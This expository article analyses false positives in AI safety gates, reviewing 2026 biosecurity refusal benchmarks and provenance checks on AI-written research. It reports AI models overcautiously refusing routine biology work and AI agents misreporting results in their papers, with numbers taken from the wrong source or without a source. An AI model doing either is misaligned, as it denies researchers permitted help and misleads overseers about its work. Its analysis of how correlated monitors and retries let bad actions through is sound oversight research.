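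Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, measured the benefit of review for a classifier that predicts when the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With its default threshold of 50%, the classifier's errors cost about 2.6 units a day. Adjusting the threshold to the costs, without a reviewer, cut this to 0.60. Sending 31% of days to a perfect simulated reviewer under Chow's rule cut it to 0.42, so most of the saving was available without review.

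When the reviewer was right only 70% of the time, the daily cost was at least 1.56, well above the cost of the adjusted threshold alone. Under a policy that Yu and colleagues designed themselves, the classifier was already right on 93% of the days sent for review, so a reviewer had to beat 93% to raise overall accuracy. When Yu and colleagues then moved the system to ten other river stations, a check for unfamiliar data sent every day to review. A research gate that escalates whatever looks unfamiliar could likewise send all work in a new field to review.

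Yu and colleagues show that scarce reviewers should start with the items that have the largest expected saving. In the running example, reviewing an item with a 1% chance of being bad saves almost 9 units. Reviewing one with a 50% chance saves 4, because blocking it would have cost only 5, so the items that look most uncertain don't come first. If the reviewers have time only for items that save more than 4 units, the band narrows to between 0.5% and 50%, just as if each review cost 5.

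The right band therefore changes with the length of the queue, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) includes this in its model. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) also lets the reviewer's accuracy change with the workload, and sets upper and lower limits on how much goes to the reviewer. In a simulation by Turan, sending more actions to a reviewer who was getting tired eventually let more dangerous ones through.

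### How false positives add up over a long workflow

An AI agent may face dozens of checks before it finishes a project. If each of *n* checks independently flags a sound project with probability *f*, and one flag is enough to stop it, the share of sound projects stopped is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

A chain of twenty checks, each with a 2% false positive rate, stops about 33% of sound projects, and a chain of fifty stops about 64%. Each check would still look accurate in its own seeded test. A model's refusal partway through an agent's task has the same effect as a failed check.

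Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *AgentPolicyForge*. They trained a language model as a guard that compares an agent's tool calls with written policies, then ran it on recordings of other agent systems, with about 15 calls in each run. The guard wrongly flagged 12 of the 18 runs that had followed the policies. If the errors were independent, a false positive rate of 7% per call would be enough to produce this result, and the guard's rate on single calls in its own test environments was between 5% and 9%. Shang and colleagues say that repeated checking explains only part of the result. Eighteen runs are also too few to estimate the rate precisely.

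One remedy is to set the cap on false positives for the whole project. If 20 independent checks together could stop no more than 5% of sound projects, each could flag only 0.26% of them. For a detector with a *d′* of 2, that would cut the catch rate at each check from 48% to 21%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) instead calibrates the threshold on complete sequences of steps, so it doesn't need to assume independence. On step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, the simple versions of this method kept false alarms within the chosen cap.

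Real checks often make the same errors. If all 20 checks always agreed, they would stop 2% of sound projects, the same as a single check. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two verdicts on the same project, a standard model (the beta-binomial) gives about 11%. This is better than the 33% for independent checks, but the losses fall mostly on the kind of project that all the checks tend to reject, which may well be the most original kind.

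Chained checks also protect less when they make the same errors. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several gates on 1,119 labelled agent actions. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A judge paired with fixed text-matching rules missed 1.3%, almost exactly what independence predicts, although the rules alone missed more than either judge did. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that six leading AI judges carried about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five judges built on openly available models raised the figure to 3.8.

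Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, explains that later checks add so little because the bad items that survive the early checks are the hardest for such checks to catch. In Han's worked example, half of all answers are wrong and each check passes 30% of the wrong ones. Five independent checks would leave 0.2% of the accepted answers wrong, while five checks with a correlation of 0.3 would leave 4.7% wrong.

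Adding checks can increase the share of accepted work that is bad. Suppose that 10% of items are bad, and that a tenth of those get through a blind spot that every check shares. Each check catches 90% of the other bad items and wrongly stops 2% of sound ones. Three checks reduce the bad share of what passes from 10% to about 1.2%. Almost all the remaining bad items are then blind-spot items, which more checks won't catch, but each new check still stops some sound work. After 20 checks, the bad share is back up to 1.6%, and a third of the sound work has been stopped. A laboratory in this position should replace some of its checks with a different kind of evidence.

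If each of the 20 checks allows one retry with an independent verdict, the share of sound projects stopped falls from 33% to 0.8%. But bad items also get another try. A check that catches 90% of them on one attempt catches 81% if they get two attempts and 59% if they get five. A retry also does little for sound work when the second verdict depends on the same objection as the first.

Many AI systems generate new candidates until one passes a check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the error rate and cost of such a loop when the check is imperfect. Han writes that rejecting correct answers reduces "throughput, not precision", but Han's general formula shows that it reduces both. Suppose half the candidates are right and the check passes 10% of the wrong ones. If it passes 98% of the right ones, 9% of accepted answers are wrong. If it passes only half of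 the right ones, 17% are wrong, because the extra attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. Such a loop also handles discoveries poorly. If the check tends to reject surprising answers, the system will keep retrying until it produces an ordinary one.

### The argument from catastrophic losses

So far a miss has cost at most a few thousand units. For the worst hazards, such as an engineered pandemic, the loss could be so large that it seems to justify blocking nearly everything. The argument has three premises:

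1. Some research could contribute to a catastrophe whose loss *L* is 100 million times the value *V* of a typical piece of sound work.
2. For almost any item, the probability that it will do so is at least some small number, say one in a million, because no gate can rule it out.
3. A gate should block an item when *pL* exceeds (1 − *p*)*V*.

With *V* = 10 and *L* = 1 billion, the threshold is one in 100 million. An item with a one-in-a-million chance of being bad has an expected loss of 1,000 units if it passes and 10 if the gate blocks it, so the gate should block almost everything. Human review barely helps, because even if reviewers clear only 1% of bad items, the gate should block anything above about one in a million without review.

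The conclusion follows, but the second premise is false for most research. If ten million requests a year each carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, we should expect ten catastrophes a year. Failing to prove that a risk is below one in a million is also not evidence that it is that high. A defender of precaution may answer that new capabilities have no track record, so a gate should use the worst plausible probability. That is reasonable for work with a known route to mass harm, such as making a virus more transmissible, but it does not justify blocking a measurement of a black hole.

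Even for dangerous topics, the rule should count only the risk that a block removes, not the total risk. Suppose an item carries a one-in-a-million risk, but anyone who wants the information can find most of it in a textbook, so blocking the item removes only 1/200 of that risk. The block then prevents an expected loss of 5 units and destroys work worth 10 units. A gate can catch many dangerous items yet remove little risk. When Yang added rules about cloud services to the text-matching gate, the gate's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but three AI judges together would have stopped everything the new rules caught.

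The precautionary reply is that every gatekeeper can claim its own refusal would make little difference because the others would answer. If five AI companies all answer a dangerous question for that reason, they leave in place a risk that they could mostly have removed by refusing together. Nobody can estimate the share of the risk that one refusal removes well enough to tell one part in 200 from one part in 50, and that difference would reverse the decision. The reply is strong where a few providers control access and could agree on a common threshold, but weak where the information is already in libraries.

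Blocked work might also have prevented a catastrophe. If a sound item has a probability *s* of averting a loss as large as *L*, then *V* must include *sL*. When *L* is very large, it dominates both sides of the rule and cancels out, so the gate should block only if *p* is greater than about *s*. A large *L* by itself therefore doesn't favour blocking. Cass Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) makes the more general argument that a strict precautionary principle forbids both action and inaction when each carries risks.

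Defenders of precaution reply that *p* and *s* are rarely equal. One successful attacker can cause a pandemic, while a single blocked query seldom decides whether a vaccine exists, and a vaccine researcher can often get the same help through a route for vetted users. But an attacker must also complete many further steps, so which probability is larger has to be judged separately for each topic. The route for vetted users helps only if it exists and works quickly enough to matter in an outbreak.

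A third objection is that the argument treats a block as final. A laboratory can lift a block when it learns more, but nobody can undo a pandemic. This difference supports holding a dangerous-looking item until someone has examined it, but does not by itself justify refusing it permanently. Advocates of precaution use the same difference to argue for a lower threshold. If a block causes only a short delay, *V* is small. With *L* = 1,000, reducing *V* from 10 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 1% to 0.01%. In a related argument, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth giving up some benefit now to avoid an irreversible choice while information is still improving.

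The reply is right as long as someone lifts the mistaken blocks. If the queue is too long for anyone to reach a held item, the hold is in effect a refusal, and the full *V* is lost. Some delays also cause irreversible losses, as when a supernova fades before the telescope can observe it or patients die before a treatment arrives. A laboratory that relies on holds could give each one a deadline and count any item held past its deadline as a block.

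### Who may set the losses?

Setting *V* and *L* means judging how harmful each kind of error is, and philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether technical experts should make such judgements.

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner argued that we should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Passing an item through a safety gate carries the same kind of risk, because it means accepting the hypothesis that the item is sound.

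Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. The same evidence about a batch of polio vaccine might justify giving it to animals but not to children, and the scientist cannot know every use in advance. On this view a gate should output a probability, and someone else should supply *V* and *L*.

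Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, offer a practical way to do this. They convert the probability, *p*, into the ratio of harms (a miss relative to a false positive) at which the decision changes, (1 − *p*)/*p*. In one of their examples, a woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms has a 6% chance of developing symptoms. Antibiotics are worthwhile only if failing to treat her would be at least 16 times as bad as treating her unnecessarily, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be. If a gate gave an item a 2% chance of being bad, the decision-maker would need to judge only whether a miss was more than 49 times as harmful as a false positive, which is easier than putting an exact value on either.

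Jeffrey's division of labour has two weaknesses here. An automatic gate may handle thousands of items an hour, too many for anyone to read each probability, so someone still has to choose a threshold in advance. The probability itself also depends on earlier judgements. Heather Douglas argued this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A rule for classifying the borderline slides makes one kind of error more likely and the other less likely, before anyone calculates a probability.

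The measured performance of a safety gate also depends on choices about labelling and scoring. Turan had a language model label the same 125 agent actions in three roles with different attitudes to risk. It labelled 87 of them safe in its pragmatic role but only 45 in its cautious role. A gate trained on one set of labels would give different probabilities from a gate trained on the other. Yang found that one AI judge missed 1.4% of bad actions if sending an action to a human counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it did not. Developers who publish error rates should therefore also publish their labelling and scoring rules, so that others can see which judgements affected the figures.

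In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas also argues that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not count as evidence themselves. A developer who fears misses may therefore lower the threshold but should not inflate the probabilities. If the developer inflated them, a laboratory that applied its own high value of *L* would count the same fear twice and block more sound work than anyone intended.

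People entitled to set the losses may still give inconsistent answers. In a Rwandan study that de Rooij and colleagues review, 28 health professionals said they would treat a patient for tuberculosis once the probability of disease reached about 52%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was about 3%, or 12% after adding costs and the regret of treating someone unnecessarily. By Nixon's formula, a 52% threshold implies that failing to treat a sick patient is slightly less harmful than treating a healthy one, while a 3% threshold implies that it is more than 30 times as harmful. Before a gate goes into use, whoever sets its threshold could state both the losses and the probability at which they would block, and resolve any inconsistency.

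## Tests of AI biosecurity safeguards on legitimate research

AI companies use safety gates to block requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, and biologists complain that these gates also block ordinary research. In 2026 several groups published seeded tests that can check this complaint. Most of the tests pair legitimate requests with hazardous ones, so they measure both false positives and misses.

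A request to an AI model often has to pass two gates. The first is a filter that the provider may run outside the model, usually a classifier that scores the text. If the score is too high, the provider's programming interface (API) blocks the request before the model decides whether to answer it. The second gate is the model itself, which its developers have trained to decline some requests. A filter mainly judges the surface features of the text, whereas a model working as an agent can examine the data and work out what an experiment would produce before it decides.

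### Routine work and hidden hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal, which the biology software company LatchBio released in July 2026, tests both gates on research tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes the 107 tasks, which 14 experts wrote. Sixty-one are routine analyses adapted from published papers, and the other 46 are fictional projects that resemble research but conceal a biosecurity hazard. An agent should do the routine tasks and refuse the hazardous ones. Sixteen configurations, each a model combined with the software that lets it use tools, attempted every task three times.

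The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with hidden hazards. Nearly all refused the routine tasks more often. The gap widened from biosafety level 1, which covers microbes that rarely make healthy people ill, to level 3, which covers agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds.

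Most refusals came from the providers' filters. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5 before the model processed them, and the model itself refused another 4%.

In a second version of the test, the agent judged whether anyone should accept the task instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 refused 60% of routine tasks in one configuration. The filter still accounted for 40 points of this, but the model's own share had risen to 20. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok also caught slightly more hidden hazards, 14.5% to 19.6% compared with 13% before. LatchBio sees this as a sign that reasoning could improve detection, but calls the estimates preliminary because the filters left few decisions to the models. GPT-5.5's refusals of routine work rose more than its hazard detection did, so telling the model to look for danger may mostly have made it more cautious.

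### Why a different threshold would not help

Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks had a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio attributes this to surface wording. Papers on infectious disease are full of words like "pathogen" that might trigger a filter, and the hazardous tasks contained fewer of them. A filter that reacts to such words will tend to score the routine tasks higher.

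Changing the threshold cannot fix a gate that tends to score routine tasks as more dangerous than hazardous ones. Suppose routine tasks score on average 0.3 standard deviations higher than hazardous tasks, which makes *d′* negative. A threshold that stops 40% of routine tasks then stops only 29% of hazardous ones. Lowering it to stop 59% of hazardous tasks also stops 70% of routine ones. At every threshold, the gate stops a larger share of routine tasks than of hazardous ones, so refusing tasks at random would do better. Improving both rates requires different evidence, such as what the work would produce or who is asking for it.

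The correlation alone doesn't prove that the filters discriminate badly. If 16 good detectors had different thresholds, the strict ones would also refuse more requests of every kind. The stronger evidence is that the refusal rate was higher for routine work than for hazardous tasks. That result depends partly on how the experts designed the hazardous tasks, because gates do better when the danger is easier to see.

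In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in a set involved the same type of task, but one targeted a harmless human protein, one a protein from a serious pathogen, and one a toxin or other protein from a tightly regulated organism. They also wrote 15 openly harmful requests as a control. They ran every request five times on each of 19 models. The table shows results for five of the models, where discrimination is the refusal rate for regulated targets minus the rate for human proteins.

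| Model | Human proteins refused | Regulated targets refused | Discrimination | Openly harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many human-protein requests as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 already refused every request that was openly harmful or involved a regulated target. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests of any model, yet it barely distinguished between harmless and regulated targets.

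A weakness of the discrimination score is that requests about regulated targets can be legitimate. One request was for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which is how some antitoxins work. Gemini's low score may therefore reflect a choice to help with such research. It partly answered 64% of the requests about regulated targets, with caveats, but refused almost all the openly harmful requests.

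Wording also probably does not fully explain the false positives. On human proteins, Anthropic's models refused 84% of requests to design an enzyme but only 10% of requests to predict a structure, so the kind of task mattered as well as the target. Weidener and colleagues did not test paraphrases, and they say they cannot rule out a keyword filter.

### The same words with a different purpose

*SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models react to a query's vocabulary or its purpose. It has 2,400 harmful queries and 600 benign ones in 12 disciplines, from chemistry to law. AI models generated the harmful queries from lists of regulated substances and records of real incidents. Each benign query reuses the alarming terms of a harmful one but concerns defence, detection or emergency response, such as how an emergency department should triage a patient who may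 have inhaled anthrax. Human annotators inspected every query.

A program first searches each answer for stock refusal phrases. An answer that contains one counts as a refusal unless an AI judge finds that it still gives substantive information. This scoring method agreed with human labels on 498 of 500 answers. The table shows nine of the 31 systems tested.

| System | Benign queries refused | Harmful queries refused |
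|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8% | 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.0% | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.7% | 53.7% |
| DeerFlow agent running Qwen3.5-35B | 88.3% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B alone | 16.8% | 64.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.8% | 61.2% |
| o3 | 16.8% | 82.2% |

Of the 31 systems, only the first five refused benign queries more often than harmful ones, and DeepSeek-R1's gap is too small to mean much. Across the 19 standard language models, the two refusal rates have a correlation of only about 0.27, so these models differ in how well they distinguish harmful queries from benign ones as well as in how strict they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused far fewer benign queries than the larger Sonnet 4.6 and somewhat more harmful ones. A model can therefore avoid refusing a question just because it contains alarming words, at least when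 the question's purpose is clear.

The refusal rate for harmful queries is also an imperfect measure of safety, because a model that refuses few of them can still answer cautiously. GPT-5.4 refused only 19% of them, but Li and colleagues rated its answers the least harmful of any standard model's. They rated o3's answers among the most harmful.

The software around a model can greatly change how often the model refuses benign queries. Qwen3.5-35B refused 17% of them by itself and 88% inside the DeerFlow research agent. DeepSeek-R1's refusal rate fell from 55% by itself to zero inside the same agent. A laboratory that wants to know its false positive rate therefore has to test the system it will run.

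### Zero refusals in 288 plans

Screening a structured plan is another way to avoid judging a request by its wording. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a program that checks an AI agent's plan to edit a genome before anyone orders the DNA. The program applies rules about what the edit would insert and where, the edit's type and size, and whether offspring would inherit it, then allows the plan, flags it for review or refuses it. In a test on 288 legitimate plans, it refused none.

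Zero observed refusals doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the gate refuses a share *p* of legitimate plans, and the plans are independent, the chance of seeing no refusals in 288 plans is (1 − *p*)^288. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^288 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/288) ≈ 1.03%.

If the true refusal rate were above 1.04%, a run of 288 plans without a refusal would happen less than 5% of the time. The 1.04% comes from a common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 independent plans without a refusal.

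The 288 plans were far from independent. Of these, 280 came from one template for switching off a single gene and differed only in the gene's name. Another seven differed from each other only in the length of DNA to delete, and the last was a plan for a mouse model of disease. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that the effective number of independent cases is closer to three. With *n* = 3, the same formula gives an upper bound of 63.2%.

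Adding more gene names to the template would make the first bound look better without revealing much about real use, because a fixed rule that passes one of these plans will probably pass most of the others. False refusals are more likely to come from plans that no template covers. Ali and colleagues found and corrected two ways in which phrasing could cause a false refusal, both outside the set of 288.

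The result also covers only refusals. A sound plan that BioFirewall flagged for review would not count against it, even though the review takes someone's time. The result also doesn't show that the gate catches anything, since a gate that allowed every plan would have zero refusals too. In a separate test, a classifier for toxin-like proteins caught 72% of them and flagged 4 of 362 harmless sequences. The catch rate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 43% to 89%. The released screen doesn't use this classifier.

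The same formula applies to the other tests. Even a model that refused none of the 61 routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal could wrongly refuse up to 4.8% of similar tasks. Repeating each task three times hardly lowers this limit, because a filter checks the same text each time.

### What counts as a wrong refusal

The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal aren't necessarily harmless. They include work on viruses and toxins, some of it at the highest biosafety level. Publication of a method doesn't settle whether an AI system should help an anonymous user carry it out. A company might reasonably refuse to help the public with such a task but allow it for a verified virologist.

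*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its test. Experts at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and elsewhere wrote 542 prompts in three groups. The first 249 cover the most dangerous topics, and models should refuse them for all general users. Another 149 concern legitimate research that someone could misuse, and models should answer them only for vetted researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some are about risky subjects, and models should answer them for anyone. Refusing a prompt from the second group is therefore a false positive only when the user is a vetted researcher.

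False positives looked much rarer by this standard. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that almost all of the 52 models tested answered nearly every harmless prompt, and that the lowest score was 75%. Most of the wrong refusals were of questions that bordered on dangerous knowledge. Some of the difference from LatchBio's results must come from the tasks, since answering a question is different from analyzing pathogen data. But the two groups also define legitimate work differently, and some refusals that LatchBio counts as errors might be correct under SecureBio's policy.

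The BioTIER results also include a filter that seems to have helped. While SecureBio was preparing the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous prompts rose from 46% to 74%, mostly because of new API-level blocks. The share of harmless prompts it answered did not fall. The objections to filters that react to wording therefore don't apply to every filter, especially when a user asks directly for something dangerous.

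### Results on newer models

Providers have since released newer models and changed the filters on some existing ones. LatchBio ran BioSecBench-Refusal on Grok 4.6 and found that it was the only model tested that, regardless of the software it ran in, refused more than half of the hidden hazards and answered more than half of the routine tasks. Nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself, which appeared to consider the purpose of each experiment. This supports the idea that reasoning about purpose can distinguish tasks that a filter confuses. However, a gate could meet both thresholds while refusing almost half of all legitimate work. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 did worse, so a model's name alone does not identify the gate.

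Claude Opus 5.5 changed even faster. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the model answered 37.3% of BioTIER's harmless prompts on October 29, 2026, and 56.7% a week later. Its refusal rate on hazardous prompts stayed near 99%. The increase in answers came from fewer API-level blocks, so Anthropic had probably adjusted its filter.

This is consistent with the argument about thresholds. The hazards in BioTIER are easier to recognise than those in BioSecBench-Refusal, and a filter that catches 99% of them is on the flat part of its ROC curve, where raising the threshold can unblock a lot of legitimate research while letting few hazards through. Anthropic may also have improved the classifier. The BioTIER scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart, or to tell whether the filter now misses more hidden hazards.

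Grok 4.7's refusals of hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in a month, also because of changes in API-level blocks. But it was already answering about 97% of harmless prompts, so the changes could unblock little legitimate work. Most models are more lenient than either of these. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its own model a score of 64.6% on the hazardous prompts, which placed it second among 13 models.

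Opus 5.5 still refused 43% of BioTIER's harmless prompts in November. Many of those prompts are deliberately close to the boundary, so the figure can't be applied to biologists' legitimate requests as a whole. If 5% of legitimate requests resembled the prompts and were refused at the same rate, and the gate refused 0.5% of the rest, the overall false positive rate would be about 2.6%. If 20% resembled them, it would be about 9%. Estimating the real rate requires a sample of users' actual requests, which a test set written by experts cannot provide.

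Ordinary questions can also trigger a refusal. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) reports that in September a researcher and a colleague asked Opus 5.5 how a laboratory method removes human cells from clinical samples before DNA sequencing. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. The same researcher reports that an earlier version of Opus once refused to explain *k*-mer, a basic genetics term for a short stretch of sequence, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. These anecdotes cannot establish a refusal rate, but they suggest that the 0.5% assumed for ordinary requests should not be set to zero.

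## Tests of provenance, novelty and fault checks in automated research

After a request passes a biosecurity filter, an automated research system may also check whether its ideas are new, whether its experiments ran as planned and whether anyone can trace the numbers in its papers to their source. In October 2026, two groups tested novelty and provenance checks in enough detail to show how much sound work those checks block. There is much less evidence on fault checks.

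### An integrity gate that 21 of 135 papers passed

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine AI agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists who had worked on the original papers proposed the directions and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. Each agent submitted a paper with its code and logs. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, then graded all 135 submissions, and none met every condition.

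Most submissions failed on integrity. The judge checked whether the numbers in a paper traced to the logs, whether the described method matched the code, and whether the agent had tuned its method on data reserved for testing. The judge applied about 18 such criteria to each submission, and the agents knew them in advance. The judge graded each submission four times. A criterion needed at least three passes, and a single failed criterion failed the whole submission. Only 21 submissions passed: eleven from GPT-6 Astra itself, six from GPT-5.6 Sol and four from Claude Opus 5.5.

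Small error rates add up over many criteria. If the judge wrongly failed each sound criterion 2% of the time, independently of the others, about 30% of entirely sound submissions would fail. Requiring only 90% of the criteria, which usually allows one failure, would let 31 submissions pass instead of 21, so about ten submissions failed because of one or two criteria.

The same fragility appeared when Lee and colleagues had two AI judges each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra reached the same integrity verdict all four times for 87% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 69%. Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual criteria, but when its grades changed, the change more often affected a criterion that decided the verdict.

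Lee and colleagues also compared the official judge with human experts, who read AI-written follow-ups to their own papers and listed the major weaknesses. The judge agreed with about 80% of the weaknesses that its criteria covered. This comparison starts from the experts' lists, so it mainly tests whether the judge misses weaknesses. The experts would have had to review the judge's complaints and say which were wrong to measure its false positive rate.

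A second judge gives some idea of how much the pass rate depends on the grader. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12, compared with the official judge's six. The two disagreed on eight submissions, seven of which Claude passed and the official judge failed. If Claude graded the rest of the benchmark the same way, it would pass very roughly 50 of the 135 submissions.

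Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight models last, so the ranking looks more reliable than the pass rate. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might reflect bias towards models from its own family, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance in 30 submissions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not determine which judge was right in the eight disputed cases, so the number of false positives among the 114 failures is unknown.

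### Real numbers in the wrong place

Careless reporting seems to have been far more common than cheating in the 114 failed submissions, which Lee and colleagues describe as "not honest". According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the criterion that the paper should match the code failed 52% of the time, and the one that numbers should be traceable failed 38% of the time. Criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as typing results into the code by hand, failed about 1% of the time. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repeat runs when there had been nine. Stopping such a paper is a false positive only if the gate is meant to catch fabrication alone.

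Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the 211 results, 158 traced to the result that the paper described, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six had no source in the files. After correcting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were in the files but belonged to something else. One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline. Another reported a standard deviation as if it were the error itself. The six numbers without a source in the files were not clearly invented, since some came from earlier literature.

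The simplest provenance check, value matching, looks for the reported number anywhere in the agent's output. In a hand-labelled sample, it accepted all 158 traceable numbers but also 50 of the 53 unsupported ones. The OmniScientist system uses a check of this kind and rejects a result if any reported number is missing from what its programs printed. Li and colleagues report that 30 of the system's 36 papers scored at least 7 out of 10 for factual accuracy with two AI reviewers, but one scored 1, although it had passed the same check as the others.

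Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no AI model. It handles each number in three steps.

1. **Value matching.** The checker finds every value in the agent's result files that rounds to the reported number. It leaves out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, because a number in the agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
2. **Context scoring.** It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels attached to each match. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(distinct words in both) × √(words in the paper's context). If the paper's context has nine words, the label has six and they share four, the score is 4/(√11 × √9), or about 0.40. The best match must score at least 0.12.
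3. **Decoys.** In a file full of similar values, a wrong number can score well by luck. The checker therefore makes ten false versions of the number by shifting its last digits, and scores them in the same way. For 0.4583, the decoys lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593. The real number must beat all ten.

A number that passes all three steps is "certified". If the value exists but the checker cannot tie it to the right result, the number is "unattributed". If there is no usable match, the number is "untraced".

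One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", which scored 0.38. No decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker left the number unattributed. The human annotator also judged that it came from the wrong source.

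Context scoring and decoys catch different errors. Adding the context score raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Decoys did not raise that share further, but they matter if an agent invents a number. In a separate test, the checker certified 19% of deliberately false values without the decoy step and 1.3% with it.

### Why "unverified" does not mean "false"

The strict checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). A certificate is therefore good evidence that a number came from the source the paper gives, though the experiment behind it may still be flawed.

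The absence of a certificate is much weaker evidence. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 72% of the uncertified numbers in their first sample were traceable, and 57% in a second, held-out sample. In the table, each check counts as a gate that stops whatever it does not accept. The verifier in the last row is Claude Opus 5.5, which was given the same passage and three best matches as the human annotators.

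| Check | Unsupported numbers stopped (of 53) | Traceable numbers stopped (of 158) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Strict checker | 46 | 80 | 37% |
| LLM verifier | 34 | 8 | 81% |

A laboratory that treated "uncertified" as "false" would be wrong about most of the numbers it rejected. It would reject about half of the traceable numbers in this sample. In whole papers it would reject between 61% and 66% of them, because the sample contains a larger share of certified numbers than a typical paper does. The submissions averaged about 147 checkable numbers each, so blocking a paper for a single uncertified number would block practically every paper.

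The LLM verifier made the opposite error. It stopped only 5% of the traceable numbers but let through 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. It stopped all six numbers that had no source and were apparently invented. The 19 it missed were all real values from the wrong source, which was the more common problem.

Many of the strict checker's false flags came from the way an agent wrote up its work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had failed to certify. In 13 cases, the checker found the right entry but gave it a score too low to certify the number, typically because the sentence reported several numbers. In six cases, the number was in a dense grid of similar results, and the decoys scored equally well. In the other 18, a different entry, often a line in a log, scored higher than the right one. A thorough study that varies many settings will produce such sentences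 and grids, so it may get more false flags than a study with one main result.

The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in those of the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker recognised traceable numbers equally often for Sol and for the other agents combined. Traceability alone can hardly explain Astra's result. If 92% of the certificates given to Astra's numbers were right, the checker must have recognised at least 70% of Astra's traceable numbers, about twice its overall recognition rate. Astra probably also labels its files more clearly. Agents that copied values into their papers automatically from well-labelled files would therefore make fewer errors and trigger fewer false flags, with no change to the threshold.

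### New ideas that novelty checks reject

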